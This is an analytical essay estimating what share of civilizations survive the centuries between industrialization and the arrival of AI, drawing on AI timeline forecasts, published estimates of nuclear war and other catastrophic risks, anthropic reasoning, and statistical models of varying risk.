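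AI is weaker when a task requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, as projected from benchmark scores, with data from inside AI companies. The projected length is 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found.

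AI therefore outperforms most people at a lot of well-specified work but does not yet match them at most intellectual work. By that stricter standard, Earth's interval has not ended.

### Forecasts for the remaining years

Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said this was at least most of a decade away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

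Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. His median date for full automation is 2040, as given in the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Patel (2026). He gives about a 20 percent chance that rapid self-improvement produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast with Lifland, puts that chance above 50 percent. They differ mainly over whether AI can greatly speed up AI research without more computing power. Kokotajlo thinks it probably will, and Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident.

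The two early forecasts are not independent, since both draw on METR's estimate that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI. The estimate surprised Lifland and colleagues. Even under their most aggressive model, an effect this large by November 2026 had less than a 4 percent chance. The forecasts moved this far in three months and could move again.

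These forecasts are also for AI that does more than match people at most intellectual work, so the interval should end somewhat before the dates they give. But even if we use those dates, the length of Earth's interval hardly changes. If AI arrives in 2027, the interval since 1776 is 251 years, and if it arrives in 2040, it is 264 years, only 5 percent longer. At a constant collapse risk of 0.2 percent a year, the chance of surviving the interval falls from 61 to 59 percent. Even if AI arrived only in 2100, the chance would be 52 percent. It would drop below half only if AI took until about 2123 or later.

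The same delay matters more for the exposure window, which is shorter. Counting from 1945, the window is 82 years if AI arrives in 2027 and 95 if it arrives in 2040. At a risk of 0.5 percent a year, the chance of surviving until AI arrives is 66 percent for 2027, 62 percent for 2040 and 46 percent for 2100. A delay would reduce the chance by more than this if the danger is growing, because it adds the most dangerous years.

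Most of the interval between industrialization and AI has already passed, so the disagreement about when AI will arrive matters much more for the risk facing people alive now than for the total risk over the interval. If the risk of collapse is 0.5 percent a year, the chance of a collapse before AI is 0.5 percent with AI one year away and about 7 percent with AI 14 years away.

### What one interval implies about others

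Earth's interval is a single observation. If humans are a random example of an industrial species, our interval has an even chance of being shorter than the median. Another civilization might take much longer because of scarce fuel, a small population, little interest in science, a moratorium on dangerous technology or a disaster that sets it back.

The median interval could be far from Earth's 250 years if intervals vary widely, and we can't tell from one case how much they vary. Suppose intervals follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two thirds of them within a factor of three of the median, and that before looking at Earth we thought every order of magnitude equally likely for the median. After observing one interval of 250 years, we would then put the chance that the median is above 347 years at 38 percent. If the risk of collapse is 0.2 percent a year, half of civilizations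 would survive an interval of 347 years, and fewer would survive a longer one. The chance is 21 percent if two thirds of intervals are within a factor of 1.5 of the median, and 44 percent if they are within a factor of ten. Earth's case is therefore some evidence that intervals are usually short enough for at least half of civilizations to survive them at that level of risk, but weak evidence unless civilizations develop at similar speeds.

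### How the pace of technology sets the length

Michael Garrett's work on how long a civilization stays detectable includes a formula for the time between two levels of technology. Garrett assumes that a civilization's technological level grows exponentially, so that after t years it is

K(t) = K₀e^(αt),

where K₀ is the starting level and α is the growth rate. Solving for the time it takes to rise from level K₁ to level K₂ gives

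T = ln(K₂ / K₁) / α.

Since α is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, this is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. Garrett uses a millionfold rise, or about 20 doublings, as a rough guess at how much a technology improves before it becomes obsolete. In the slow case, technology doubles every 100 years and the rise takes about 2,000 years. The moderate case, with doublings every 25 years, gives the 500 years of detectability mentioned earlier, and the rapid case, with doublings every five years, gives the 100 years. The slow and moderate doubling times come from Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge was growing before 1900 and around 1950. *SETI's blind spot* adds a case in which the rise takes less than 20 years, but the civilizations in that case are run by superintelligent machines, so they have already reached AI.

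These times are not estimates of the interval. Garrett's range runs from the weakest signals our instruments could detect to technologies too advanced for us to recognize, and there is no reason to think that the rise from the first factories to AI is equally large. But the relationship between pace and time also applies to the interval, so a civilization that advances half as fast takes twice as long. The size of the rise matters less because the formula uses its logarithm. Increasing the rise from a factor of a million to a factor of ten billion makes the time only 1.7 times as long.

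Fuller's doubling times allow a rough calculation for Earth. At 100 years per doubling, human knowledge doubled a little more than once between 1776 and 1900. If it doubled once more by 1950 and every 25 years after that, it had doubled a little over five times by 2026, about a fortyfold rise. A civilization that needed the same rise but doubled its knowledge only once a century would take about 530 years, while one that doubled it every 25 years from the start would take about 130. Nobody has an agreed way to measure knowledge, so these figures show only that ordinary differences in pace could double or halve the interval.

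The formula uses a constant growth rate, but growth on Earth has sped up. *SETI's blind spot* treats the constant rate as a first approximation and notes that, if the rate changes, the answer depends on the whole history of growth. In the calculation for Earth, the first 124 years produce about one doubling and the last 76 produce three. A slow start could therefore add centuries to a civilization's interval while its technology is still too primitive to destroy it.

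### Averaging over fast and slow civilizations

If the interval differs between civilizations, the share that reach AI is the average of their chances of surviving it. Suppose half of civilizations take 200 years, a quarter take 500 and a quarter take 2,000, and all face a constant collapse risk of 0.2 percent a year. The two longer intervals match Garrett's moderate and slow cases, but the proportions are only illustrative.

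| Interval | Share of civilizations | Chance of surviving the interval | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 50% | 67% | 33.5% |
| 500 years | 25% | 37% | 9.2% |
| 2,000 years | 25% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| **All** | **100%** | | **43%** |

So only 43 percent reach AI. Counting only the 200-year civilizations would give 67 percent and wrongly suggest that most reach AI.

Using the mean interval is also misleading. The mean is 725 years, and a civilization that takes that long has a 23 percent chance of reaching AI before it collapses. This is too low because the slowest civilizations raise the mean a great deal, while their own chance is already so small that it can hardly fall further. If they took 20,000 years instead of 2,000, the true share would fall by less than half a percentage point, but the mean would rise to 5,225 years and the chance calculated from it would be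 nearly zero. By Jensen's inequality, the mean interval understates the share that survive whenever intervals vary and the risk is constant. In this example, a single interval of 420 years would give the correct share.

The proportion of fast civilizations matters much more than exactly how long the slowest ones take. Most civilizations reach AI if at least 65 percent take 200 years and the rest are still split evenly between 500 and 2,000 years. If 75 percent take 200 years, most reach AI no matter how slow the rest are.

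The calculation means something different if all civilizations take about the same time to reach AI and we don't know how long that is. Suppose we give a 50 percent chance to 200 years and 25 percent each to 500 and 2,000. Any one civilization still has a 43 percent chance of reaching AI. But the claim that most succeed has an even chance of being right, because it is true if the interval is 200 years and false if it is 500 or 2,000. If intervals instead vary among civilizations in those proportions, the claim is false, because only 43 percent succeed.

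Variation also makes a successful civilization's own history a poor guide to the typical interval. In the example, 78 percent of the civilizations that reach AI took 200 years, although only half of all civilizations are that fast. Humans are close to reaching AI, so we are more likely than a random industrial species to have developed quickly. This bias is smaller when the risk of collapse is lower. At a risk of 0.02 percent a year, only 55 percent of the successful civilizations would be fast, and Earth's interval would be nearly as informative as a random example. Garrett points out the opposite bias in astronomy, where searches would tend to find slow developers because they stay detectable for longer.

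### How long is too long

Solving the break-even formula for time gives the longest interval that at least half of civilizations survive at a constant risk. This is 693 years at a risk of 0.1 percent a year, 347 at 0.2 percent, 139 at 0.5 percent and 69 at 1 percent. At least half would therefore survive an interval as long as Earth's at 0.2 percent, but not at 0.5 percent. This holds whether the interval starts in 1765 or 1785 and whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2040. If a typical civilization takes 500 years to reach AI, most fail at any risk above 0.14 percent a year. If it takes 2,000 years, that threshold falls to 0.035 percent.

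These limits assume that every year of the interval is dangerous. On Earth, the years since 1945 make up about 32 percent of the interval so far. If the same fraction of every civilization's interval is dangerous, the share that reach AI in the mixed example rises from 43 to 69 percent, and most reach AI as long as the risk in the dangerous years is below 0.47 percent a year. At a risk of 0.2 percent a year, most reach AI unless civilizations typically need more than 347 years to get from their first means of destroying themselves to AI, which is over four times as long as Earth has had such means.

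## How large the yearly risk is

Nobody has measured the yearly risk of collapse. Among the possible causes, nuclear war has the most published estimates, which range from 2 percent a year down to about 0.001 percent. They differ mostly because they describe different events. The 2 percent figure is the chance that a war starts, and the 0.001 percent figure is the chance that one permanently ruins humanity's future. The break-even rate for 80 dangerous years, 0.87 percent, lies between them, so whether the risk of collapse is above or below that rate depends largely on how much damage a war would do.

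### Forecasts of nuclear war

The physicist David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize, gave the 2 percent figure in the 2026 Scientific American interview *Nuclear war may keep humanity from finding a ‘theory of everything’*. Gross says experts in the twentieth century put the risk at 1 percent a year. He doubles it because arms control treaties have ended, more countries have or want nuclear weapons, and nuclear-armed Russia is at war in Europe. In a July 2026 press release from the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, he adds that mutual deterrence works, however imperfectly, between two dominant powers but has no stable outcome among nine. These reasons suggest the risk has risen, but the doubling is his own judgement.

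Gross told his interviewer that if the risk of nuclear war is 2 percent a year, a child born today has a "mean lifetime" of about 35 years. That figure is the half-life, or median wait (ln 2 / 0.02 = 34.7 years), as it is correctly labeled in the Lindau press release. The mean wait is 50 years (1 / 0.02). At 2 percent a year, 20 percent of civilizations would avoid nuclear war for 80 years. Gross would be fairly content with 0.1 percent a year, at which 92 percent would avoid it.

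Specialists in nuclear policy give much lower figures. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among the experts and 1 percent among the superforecasters. Over about 21 years, a 5 percent chance corresponds to a yearly rate h of 0.24 percent, found by setting the chance of avoiding the event, e^(−21h), equal to 0.95. The superforecasters' 1 percent becomes about 0.05 percent a year.

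The table adds a sample of the US public from the same survey and some earlier forecasts that Williams and colleagues collected.

| Event | Forecasters | Median chance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.68% |
| Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | US public, 2024 | 10% | 0.50% |
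| At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5% | 0.24% |
| At least 10 million deaths by 2045 | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |
| At least 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 12 experts, 2022 | 8% | 0.11% |
| At least 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 88 superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 0.05% |

The highest rate in the table is for an attack of any size, even a single bomb. Experts rightly gave lower rates for worse events. But superforecasters in 2024 gave about the same yearly rate for 10 million deaths as superforecasters in 2022 gave for about 800 million deaths, so these numbers are rough. The 2024 survey also had very few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

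The experts also thought the risk of a nuclear catastrophe could change. They thought a package of six policies, including a secure crisis communications network for the leaders of nuclear states, would halve it. They gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25 percent chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk. The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it. Tripling the experts' 5 percent gives about 0.8 percent a year, which is still just below the break-even rate for 80 years.

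### From nuclear war to collapse

A nuclear war causes collapse only if it grows large enough and does enough damage to stop progress towards AI everywhere. The hazard rate from nuclear war is therefore a product:

collapse rate = (yearly rate of war) × (chance that a war becomes all-out) × (chance that an all-out war causes collapse).

This assumes that smaller wars never cause collapse. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is Gross's 2 percent, half of nuclear wars become all-out, and 80 percent of those cause collapse, then the collapse rate is 0.8 percent a year and 53 percent of civilizations survive 80 years. If 60 percent of nuclear wars become all-out, the rate is 0.96 percent and 46 percent survive. At Gross's rate, most civilizations survive 80 years only if fewer than 43 percent of nuclear wars cause collapse.

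The next table shows the share of civilizations that survive 80 years for Gross's war rate and for the experts' rate.

| Chance that a nuclear war causes collapse | War rate of 2% | War rate of 0.24% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 83% |
| 43% | 50% | 92% |
| 20% | 73% | 96% |
| 10% | 85% | 98% |
| 2% | 97% | 99.6% |

At the experts' rate, most civilizations survive even if every nuclear war that kills 10 million people also ends industry. The consequences of a war change this conclusion only if wars are about as frequent as Gross thinks.

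Gross assumes that nearly everyone would die and says that what we call civilization could vanish in 24 hours. But in the same interview he worries about a "small nuclear war" that would kill a few hundred million people, so his 2 percent estimate presumably includes wars that some industrial countries would survive.

Toby Ord is much more optimistic. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he gives a 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century and a 2 percent chance that such a war would end humanity's potential. Together, these imply a risk of one in a thousand per century, or 0.001 percent a year, that nuclear war ends humanity's potential. Nuclear winter is the cooling that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. Carl Sagan thought it could cause human extinction, but today's researchers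 on it don't expect it to, which Ord finds persuasive. He also finds it hard to see why civilization would collapse in New Zealand, which is an unlikely target and could fish for food.

Ord's 2 percent is probably far too low for the question about AI, because he is thinking of a collapse so deep that no civilization remains anywhere, as was the case 15,000 years ago. He acknowledges that smaller collapses could matter more. He also mentions that New Zealand might no longer be able to get microprocessors from China. A country could have farms, trawlers and power stations and still be unable to make the chips that AI requires, which would stop progress towards AI, at least for a long time. Whether a smaller collapse prevents AI or only delays it depends on recovery, and Ord says people's estimates of the chance of recovery range from 99.9 percent to 10 percent.

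Ord has since become more worried. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he says the Russian invasion of Ukraine raised the risk of nuclear war and that a new arms race is likely. His 2020 figure was low partly because nobody had described a scientific pathway from a war with existing arsenals to human extinction. Larger arsenals would weaken that reason, so they could raise both the chance of a war and the chance that it causes collapse.

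### Dangers other than nuclear war

Small yearly risks from different dangers can be added together, and natural disasters contribute very little to the total. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, derive the limits on natural extinction that appear in Rodriguez's recovery estimates. If the extinction rate were about 1 in 870,000 a year, the genus *Homo* would have had only a one-in-ten chance of lasting the roughly two million years it has, so the true rate is probably lower. The more cautious limit, 1 in 14,000 a year, is based only on the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* and excludes only rates that would have given our species at most a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. Even at that rate, the risk over 250 years is less than 2 percent.

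A natural disaster could end industry without killing everyone, so natural collapses must be more frequent than natural extinctions. The most frequent candidate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list is a volcanic eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres. Published estimates put the frequency of such eruptions at once in 17,000 years or once in 1.1 million years. The higher frequency gives a 1.5 percent chance of one in 250 years. Such an eruption might not cause collapse. Archaeological evidence shows that people in South Africa thrived before and after the largest eruption of the past two million years.

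The survival record gives no similar reassurance about human-made dangers, because our ancestors never faced them. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, reports that Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe at one in six over the next century, or 0.18 percent a year. Existential catastrophe means extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. More than half of the total is a one-in-ten chance of disaster from AI more intelligent than humanity, which would come too late to count here. Excluding it leaves about 7 percent per century, or 0.08 percent a year. Nearly all of this comes from engineered pandemics and human-made dangers not yet identified. Ord puts each of these two categories at about one in 30 per century.

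At 0.08 percent a year, 94 percent of civilizations would survive 80 years. Ord's figure leaves out collapses from which people recover. All collapses together would have to be about eleven times as common as permanent ones to reach the break-even rate, which is possible because mild disasters are usually more common than severe ones. Ord's numbers are also very uncertain. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he says they are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

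### How long past states lasted

Many societies have collapsed in the past, but on a smaller scale. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues used survival analysis, the method researchers use for human mortality, to study how long 324 premodern states lasted. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. But a state's risk of ending rises steeply for its first two centuries and then levels off, so a few states last for millennia. The website Resilience reports that a separate database of 291 societies gave similar results.

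The researchers suggest that environmental damage and growing inequality make older states more fragile, so that they collapse after droughts or invasions they might once have survived. If industrial civilization becomes more fragile in the same way, its yearly risk would rise for most of the interval before AI, and an estimate based on its early survival would be too low.

The 336-year mean lifetime that Kipping and colleagues report for past civilizations fits a constant risk rather than a rising one. They took the lifetimes from a website, EnergySkeptic.com, so the 324 states are better evidence about whether the risk rises. This matters because the two patterns differ most in the first two centuries, which make up most of the interval between industrialization and AI on Earth.

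However, neither set of data measures the loss of technology, and technology often outlives the state. When the Roman Empire fell in the west, most of its cities survived, the eastern half carried on, and China and the Americas were unaffected. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans without causing even a regional collapse. For such reasons, Ord doesn't see why the lifetimes of past civilizations are relevant to a global collapse.

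Suppose ten states can each sustain advanced technology alone, and each has a 0.3 percent chance of ending in any year, the rate implied by a mean lifetime of 336 years. Each then has a 26 percent chance of ending within a century. If the states fall independently and nobody replaces them, the chance that all ten end in the same century is 0.26^10, or roughly one in 700,000. Modern states are far from independent, since they trade with each other and could fight in the same war. But Ord doubts that the whole world is now as interconnected as a single ancient civilization, as it would need to be for the old lifetimes to be relevant. The Soviet Union ended in 1991, for example, and technology continued to advance elsewhere.

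### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The simplest estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war, zero wars divided by 81 years, is zero, which is too low. A common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary year with a war and one without. This gives (0 + 1) / (81 + 2), or 1.2 percent a year.

This estimate depends heavily on the imaginary war. Kipping and colleagues start from a different assumption when they use the age of our civilization to estimate how long civilizations last. In their calculation, the most probable mean lifetime is twice the age so far. For 81 years of nuclear peace, this would give a mean wait of 162 years before a nuclear war, or a risk of about 0.6 percent a year. The same record thus gives estimates that differ by a factor of two, depending on the starting assumption.

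An upper bound depends less on such assumptions. At 3.6 percent a year, the chance of 81 peaceful years is 5 percent, so statisticians would treat higher rates as implausible. Many lower rates fit the record well enough. The chance of 81 peaceful years is 96 percent at the superforecasters' 0.05 percent a year, 82 percent at the experts' 0.24 percent, 44 percent at 1 percent and 19 percent at Gross's 2 percent. The long peace therefore favours the experts' rate over Gross's by about four to one, but it is not a further reason to trust the experts, because they knew about the peace when they made their forecasts.

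The record of industrial civilization as a whole is also too short to rule out a high risk. Ord notes that the method that makes natural extinction look very unlikely gives a risk of 50 percent per century when applied to the couple of centuries since the industrial revolution. At that rate, about 0.7 percent a year, most civilizations could survive 80 years but not 250.

Close calls suggest that the world may have avoided nuclear war by luck. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, that crisis alone added between 0.41 and 0.69 to the cumulative hazard of nuclear war, as much as a steady risk of 0.5 to 0.9 percent a year would have added since 1945. In a podcast exchange quoted in *nuclear war anthropics*, the host Julia Galef says she would have given many of the close calls about a 25 percent chance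 of war. At those odds, the world had only a 10 percent chance of getting through eight of them without war. Galef takes this as a reason to doubt her estimates, and Ord agrees that such high totals suggest a mistake. It is also possible that the estimates are right and the world was lucky.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years without one. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur. The post *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that if many worlds exist, the fact that ours has avoided a nuclear catastrophe doesn't show that the risk was low.

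A simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) shows how large the effect could be. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Humanity is still alive in a fraction 1 − P + PQ of possible histories, and in PQ of them it has survived a catastrophe. So the share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

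If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, only 9 percent of survivors find a catastrophe in their past, and the rest could easily conclude that the danger was small. If Q is zero, no survivor finds one, however high P is.

One participant in the discussion *nuclear war anthropics* replies that a nuclear war would probably leave many people alive to record it. Another answers that far fewer people would have the leisure to study such questions, perhaps a tenth as many. Suppose the one-tenth estimate is right and the risk of war is 2 percent a year. The chance of 81 peaceful years is 19 percent, but about 71 percent of the people studying such questions would be in peaceful worlds. At 0.24 percent a year, about 98 percent would be. If our being here to ask is not evidence about the risk, the peace then favours the lower rate by only 1.4 to one instead of four to one.

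*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that our survival so far is evidence that the risk is low, even though we could not have observed anything else. Among histories that have lasted this long, past catastrophes are rarer than the true risk would suggest. But a history is more likely to last this long if the risk is low. The two effects cancel out, so the bias disappears once we take our survival into account. Thomas imagines a Martian who watches Earth from a safe distance. She would have been around to see Earth destroyed, so nobody would object if she took its survival as evidence of safety. Thomas thinks people on Earth, who have the same information, should reach the same conclusion.

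Suppose a thousand civilizations each have a 0.24 percent yearly risk of nuclear war, another thousand each have a 2 percent risk, and any war kills everyone. After 81 years, about 823 of the safer civilizations and 195 of the others remain. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of civilization she lives in should be 81 percent confident that it is a safer one. Her odds are the same four to one that the Martian would give, even though no survivor could have observed a war.

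This depends on whether we should treat our existence as evidence in this way, which philosophers dispute. The post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* argues that the bias also disappears under the self-sampling assumption, a rival rule that we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from all observers who actually exist. Ord says the subject is so complicated that he avoids relying on it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues have a reply that depends less on philosophy. If the risk were very high, the few species that survived to study their past would mostly have begun doing so early, so they would see only a short history. In their simplest model, the bias can raise the upper bound on natural extinction by no more than a factor of two. The reply fails if observers need a long, fixed time to appear, because every observer would then have a long record of survival however dangerous the past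 was. This exception doesn't apply to nuclear war, since people could ask about the risk as soon as they had the weapons. If the risk were 2 percent a year, half of the civilizations with nuclear weapons would have had a war within 35 years, and people asking about the risk after 81 years would be fairly unusual.

Researchers can also check natural risks against evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. Fossils show that a typical mammal species has a less than two in a million chance of going extinct each year. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses the ages of planets to set an upper bound on the risk of cosmic disasters. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than Earth. Researchers have no such check for nuclear war, because we know of no other civilization that has had nuclear weapons.

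Our place in history might also set a minimum on the risk. According to the doomsday argument, if we are a random sample of all the people who will ever live, we are unlikely to be among the very first, so the future probably doesn't contain vastly more people than the past. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of this argument to conclude that the risk of global catastrophe is above 0.2 percent a year. The reasoning is at least as contentious as the argument about survivors, and even if one accepts it, it doesn't settle whether most civilizations reach AI. At 0.2 percent a year, most would survive even 250 years, but the true rate could be much higher.

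Even if Thomas is right, our survival is better evidence about our own risk than about the risk to other civilizations. Thomas gives the example of someone who seeks out centenarians and notices that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence that their diet is healthy, because anyone who had a fatal heart attack would not have reached 100. Similarly, if some civilizations face more risk than others, those that last long enough to ask about their risk are mostly the safer ones. In the example with two thousand civilizations, 82 percent of the safer kind survive 81 years, but only 51 percent of all civilizations do. If a survivor assumed that every civilization was as safe as hers probably is, she would greatly overestimate how many others survive.

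## How correlated risks change the result

The survival formula, e^(−H), assumes that every civilization faces the same risk. If some civilizations are much safer than others, the share that reach AI can be several times higher than the formula gives. The share also changes if one danger affects another, or if the civilizations that develop fastest are the most dangerous.

### Safe and dangerous civilizations

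Suppose half of civilizations face a collapse risk of 0.1 percent a year and the other half face 1.9 percent, so the mean is 1 percent. Over 250 years, 78 percent of the safer civilizations survive but only 0.9 percent of the others, so 39 percent of all civilizations reach AI. If every civilization faced the mean risk, only 8 percent would.

The gap arises from Jensen's inequality, applied here to risks instead of intervals. The chance of survival is a convex function of risk, falling steeply at first and then leveling off. A civilization with a risk of 1 percent a year has an 8 percent chance of reaching AI. Reducing its risk to 0.1 percent adds 70 percentage points to that chance, while raising it to 1.9 percent can remove at most 8.

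The average risk among the remaining civilizations also falls with time. In this example it starts at 1 percent a year and is 0.62 percent after 50 years, 0.36 percent after 100 and 0.12 percent after 250, although no civilization has become safer. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes an imaginary trial in which half of the patients have an undiscovered gene that makes their death rate five times as high. After five years without treatment, only 12 percent of the survivors have the gene. So even if no species changed, the risk could fall with age, a possibility that Kipping and colleagues raised.

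Risks probably vary more smoothly than in two groups. Statisticians often describe such variation with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. Let a civilization's relative risk be its own risk divided by the mean, and let v be the variance of relative risk. If relative risk follows a gamma distribution, the share of civilizations that survive is

S = (1 + vH)^(−1/v),

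where H is the cumulative hazard at the mean risk. As v approaches zero, this becomes e^(−H). The same formula appears in *Individual frailty excess hazard models in cancer epidemiology*, where it describes patients who differ in ways their doctors haven't measured.

| Variance of relative risk, v | Reach AI if the mean risk is 0.2% a year | Reach AI if the mean risk is 1% a year | Break-even mean risk |
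|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 8% | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 20% | 0.33% |
| 1 | 67% | 29% | 0.40% |
| 2 | 71% | 41% | 0.60% |
| 4 | 76% | 55% | 1.50% |

All the figures are for a 250-year interval. With v at 4, most civilizations reach AI even though the mean risk is 1 percent a year, because a few civilizations at extremely high risk account for much of that mean. Half of all civilizations face a risk of less than about 0.17 percent a year.

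Nobody has measured v for civilizations, and the gamma distribution is a guess. People use it partly because its formula is simple. *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration* gives another reason: in many models, the relative risks of survivors approach a gamma distribution over time, whatever distribution they started with. This reason is weaker for civilizations that have only just industrialized.

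The shape of the distribution matters as well as its variance. In the example with two groups, v is 0.81 and 39 percent of civilizations survive, but the gamma formula with the same v gives 25 percent. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) considers risks spread evenly between zero and some maximum K, for which average survival over T years is (1 − e^(−KT)) / (KT). If K is 2 percent a year, the mean is again 1 percent, and 20 percent of civilizations survive 250 years.

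Variation in risk between civilizations always raises the share that survive if the mean risk stays the same, but it can lower that share if the typical civilization's risk stays the same. Suppose a third of civilizations face a risk of 0.02 percent a year, a third face 0.2 percent and a third face 2 percent. Over 250 years, 52 percent of them survive, compared with 61 percent if they all faced 0.2 percent. The third facing 2 percent raises the mean risk to 0.74 percent. So if we had good evidence that 0.2 percent was typical, learning that civilizations varied this much would make us less confident that most of them reach AI.

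### Variation among people in one civilization

Sotos draws the opposite conclusion about variation. In his model, each of E actors has a yearly chance P of ending civilization. He says that letting P vary around its mean would lower the chance of survival, so his short survival times are the best case for a given mean.

This is right if the variation is among actors in the same civilization, because the civilization survives only if all of them refrain. If two actors each have a 10 percent chance of ending the civilization this year, it has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, chance of surviving. If one has a 20 percent chance and the other has none, the mean is still 10 percent, but the chance of survival falls to 80 percent.

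Differences in risk between actors usually lower the chance of survival only slightly. If a thousand actors each have a one-in-100,000 chance per year of ending their civilization, it has a 44.9 percent chance of surviving 80 years. If one actor instead has a 1 percent chance per year and the other 999 are harmless, the figure is 44.8 percent. The difference is much larger when one person is nearly certain to act. Sotos gives the example of someone who acquires the technology specifically to end civilization, so that P is 1 and civilization ends at once. If that person is one of a thousand actors and the others are harmless, the mean P is only 0.1 percent. A thousand actors who each had that P would leave a 37 percent chance of surviving the year.

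Sotos's remark is wrong if P varies between civilizations. He justifies it by the positive exponent in his survival formula, (1 − P)^(Ey). But when the exponent is above 1, the formula is convex in P, so averaging over different values of P gives a higher survival rate than using the mean P. Suppose every civilization has 10,000 capable actors, and the mean P is one in a million per year. If P is the same everywhere, 8 percent of civilizations survive 250 years. If half of civilizations have a tenth of that P and the rest have 1.9 times as much, 39 percent survive, as in the example with two groups. Sotos's survival times are therefore not a best case for a population in which some civilizations may be much more peaceful than others.

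### One unknown risk for every civilization

The figure of 39 percent, like an average over intervals, can also describe our uncertainty. If every civilization faces the same risk, and we think it equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 percent a year, then either 78 percent of civilizations reach AI or 0.9 percent do, and the claim that most reach AI has an even chance of being true. If half of civilizations face each risk instead, 39 percent reach AI and the claim is false.

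Ord points out that the same mathematics applies whether civilizations face different risks or all share one risk that the observer doesn't know. We could tell these cases apart if we could watch a thousand civilizations. If their risks differed, about 390 would reach AI. If they all shared one unknown risk, either about 780 or about 9 would.

Models of life in the Galaxy often assume that all planets share the same rates of advance and extinction. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) model life as evolving independently on each habitable planet, but through the same process and with the same rates. They then repeat the calculation with many different sets of rates. The variation between runs represents uncertainty about which rates apply in our galaxy, so the median across runs doesn't describe a mixture of planets within one galaxy.

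Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, treat the share of civilizations that become long-lived as unknown. If every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, the average share is 50 percent, and there is a 50 percent chance that most civilizations become long-lived. They then consider several independent threats, making the same assumption about the share that survives each one. With two threats, the average falls to 25 percent, and the chance that most civilizations survive both is 15 percent. With three, these figures fall to 12.5 and 3 percent. The results are pessimistic partly because the calculation splits the danger into separate threats. Listing nuclear war and engineered pandemics separately, instead of as one threat called "war", would halve the average without making any civilization less safe.

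The result also depends on whether our uncertainties about the threats are related. Suppose there are two threats, and for each we think it equally likely that 90 percent or 10 percent of civilizations survive it. If learning about one threat would tell us nothing about the other, the average chance of surviving both is 25 percent, and the chance that most civilizations survive both is also 25 percent. If the survival rates must be both high or both low, the average rises to 41 percent and the chance that most survive rises to 50 percent. Verendel and Häggström (2015) suggest in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* that the stages of life's development may be related in this way, because some possible universes may be generally better than others at producing complexity. Similarly, if intelligent species are generally good at cooperating, they may handle both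 nuclear weapons and biotechnology well.

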